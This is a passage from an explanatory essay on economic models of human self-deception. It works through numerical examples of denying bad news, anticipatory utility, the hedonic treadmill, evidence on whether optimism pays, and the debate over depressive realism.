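These comparisons are all made from Self 0's point of view. Self 1, who has to do the work, always prefers accurate information. In the example with a fixed cost of 0.35, Self 1's average payoff falls from 0.105 to 0.07 when Self 0 represses bad news. Whether the man is better off therefore depends partly on whether his earlier plans or his later feelings should count.

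### Why comfort cancels out

Someone who denies bad news for comfort gains no comfort on average if she fully corrects for her denial.

The inventor in this example owns shares she can't sell and always denies bad news about demand. If she invests in her product, her final welfare will be 1.4 if demand is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, and she knows she can't infer demand from her memory, so she always expects 0.8. The weight on her anticipatory utility, s, is 0.4.

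| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| True final welfare | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| What she expects while waiting | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effect of the error on her anticipatory utility | −0.24 | +0.24 |

The comfort she gains after bad news equals the pleasure she loses after good news, so she is left with the loss from investing in a weak market, which is 0.22 half the time, or 0.11 on average. She still denies bad news when it arrives, because denial then brings comfort worth 0.24.

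The same thing happens at any rate of denial. If q is the probability of good news, λ the probability that she recalls bad news, and r her trust in a clear memory, Bayes' rule implies that

(1−q)(1−λ) × r = q × (1−r)

A person who hides bad news from herself gains confidence when she does so, but loses confidence when she receives good news, because she distrusts it. The gain multiplied by how often she hides bad news equals the loss multiplied by how often she receives good news. So if anticipatory utility rises linearly with confidence, her gains and losses in comfort cancel out on average.

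A naive person trusts her good memories, so she keeps the pleasure of good news. If the inventor doesn't correct at all for her denial (χ = 0), she gains 0.26 after bad news and loses nothing after good news, so she is on average 0.13 better off than a realist. If χ is 0.2, roughly the degree of correction in Conlon's experiment, she is still 0.05 better off. Denial leaves her worse off only if χ is above about 0.37.

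Repressing bad news to stay motivated can also leave a person better off if they are naive about doing it. With β at 0.6, a fully naive researcher who represses bad news gets 0.173 on average, compared with 0.168 for an honest one and 0.151 for one who represses it but fully corrects for having done so. Bénabou and Tirole accept that if people had no metacognition, self-deception would always benefit them when they practised it.

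This assumes that Self 0 weighs the danger of mistakes correctly. Engelmann and colleagues found that paying people more for accuracy often did little to reduce their wishful thinking, so real people may also deny bad news when the harm from denial outweighs the comfort.

**Curvature.** The cancellation also fails if a fall in expectations hurts more than an equal rise pleases. Suppose the inventor's anticipatory utility falls by 0.8 for each unit her expectations drop below 0.8, but rises by only 0.4 for each unit they rise above 0.8. After bad news, denial spares her 0.64 of distress but loses her 0.3, because she spends 0.5 on a product that returns 0.2. After good news, her doubts leave her 0.24 worse off. Even with full correction, she is 0.05 better off on average.

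If extra confidence instead became more pleasant the more a person already had, vague beliefs would reduce her average enjoyment. Bénabou regards the relationship between confidence and enjoyment as an empirical question.

### The hedonic treadmill

The same cancellation can occur when people invest in reassuring beliefs. Bénabou calls the result a hedonic treadmill, because they keep investing to feel better about themselves but on average feel no better.

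In the earlier example, a man who has moved abroad can reassure himself that he cares about his home culture by helping with a festival. Helping lowers his utility by 0.05 if he cares and by 0.3 if he doesn't. Suppose that, without other evidence, he would be 90 percent confident that he cares. People in his position don't help if being sure that they care is worth 0.98 more to them than being sure that they don't, but they all help if it is worth 1.02 more. When everyone helps, helping is no evidence of caring, so they remain 90 percent confident.

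The larger stake adds 0.036 to the average pleasure they get from their identity, but helping costs them 0.075 on average. They are therefore worse off with more to value. (The festival may still benefit others, which this comparison leaves out.)

The treadmill also explains why escalating commitment can leave people worse off. Each further investment in a career or a faith takes resources, but it does not, on average, make someone who corrects for her bias more confident.

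### Why optimism pays in Brunnermeier and Parker's model

In Brunnermeier and Parker's optimal expectations model, a little optimism leaves people better off when they can adjust their actions smoothly, except in special cases.

The difference arises because they assume people are unaware of their own bias, so a person can be too hopeful on average without starting to doubt her hopes.

Their model also selects the beliefs that are best over a whole lifetime, so optimal expectations can't leave a person worse off than accurate beliefs would. Self 0, by contrast, decides after the news arrives. The naive inventor does too, but she still gains, because her lack of awareness preserves the comfort of denial whenever she makes the choice.

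The conclusion also depends on counting pleasure from false hopes as part of well-being. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that accurate beliefs would be best if only final outcomes counted. But they argue that people who care about the future enough to plan for it should also be able to enjoy thinking about it.

### Do optimists do better?

Bénabou and Tirole cite Manju Puri and David Robinson (2007), who found in the American Survey of Consumer Finances that more optimistic people worked more, saved more, expected to retire later and were more likely to remarry after a divorce.

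This fits the idea that confidence helps people persevere. It fits the optimal expectations model less well, since Brunnermeier and Parker predict that optimists will expect high incomes and so save too little when young.

But the correlation doesn't show that optimism caused any of these differences. People with good health and secure jobs have reason to be hopeful, and they also find it easier to work and save. Saving could also cause optimism, because someone who has saved a lot has less to fear from the future. Some optimists aren't deceiving themselves, because their prospects are good. Working more and retiring later are also not clear signs of being better off.

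To test whether optimism helps, researchers would have to change people's confidence at random and then follow their lives. Schwardmann and van der Weele did the first part by giving subjects partly random feedback, and those who became more confident were more persuasive. That is a benefit, but the experiment covered only a short task in which subjects earned money by persuading others.

There is also evidence of harm. Bénabou cites research on costly overconfidence among stock traders and company executives. A review of self-esteem research quoted by Bénabou and Tirole found that people with high self-esteem performed better after an initial failure but could also waste effort on unsolvable problems. Confidence can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether persistence is worthwhile.

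### Are depressed people more realistic?

If healthy people need illusions, depressed people might see the world more accurately. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported evidence of this in 1979. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes their experiment, in which students could press a button to try to turn on a light, but the light came on regardless of what they did. Mildly depressed students were better at noticing this, while the others overestimated their control.

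*Illusions of causality* reports that other researchers replicated this effect, known as depressive realism, under many conditions. But it may have little to do with comforting beliefs. Depressed people tend to be more passive, so they may press the button less often and get more chances to see whether the light comes on without a press. Someone who presses it nearly every time sees the light come on after many presses and rarely finds out that it would have come on anyway.

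The healthy students may not even have been wrong. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments by Rachel Msetfi and colleagues in which the effect appeared only when the light came on often and the gaps between trials were long. During the gaps, the light never came on and nobody could press the button. Suppose the light comes on in 75 percent of trials, whether or not a student presses the button. If she also counts gaps as times she didn't press, and counts as many gaps as trials without a press, the light comes on after 75 percent of presses but only 37.5 percent of the times she didn't press, so pressing seems to help.

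A more recent preregistered study, *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022), found no support for depressive realism among 246 online workers and 134 students. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports that in one sample, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, while in the other, symptoms predicted no particular bias. It adds that whether the study directly replicated the 1979 one is debatable.

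Even if depressed people reliably judged their control more accurately, that would not show that accuracy makes people depressed or that illusions keep them well. Depression could change how people approach the experimental task, or repeated failures could make them both sadder and less confident of their control. Bénabou and Tirole's model doesn't depend on this effect, since people in it can be discouraged by wrongly distrusting good news as well as by accurately remembering bad news.
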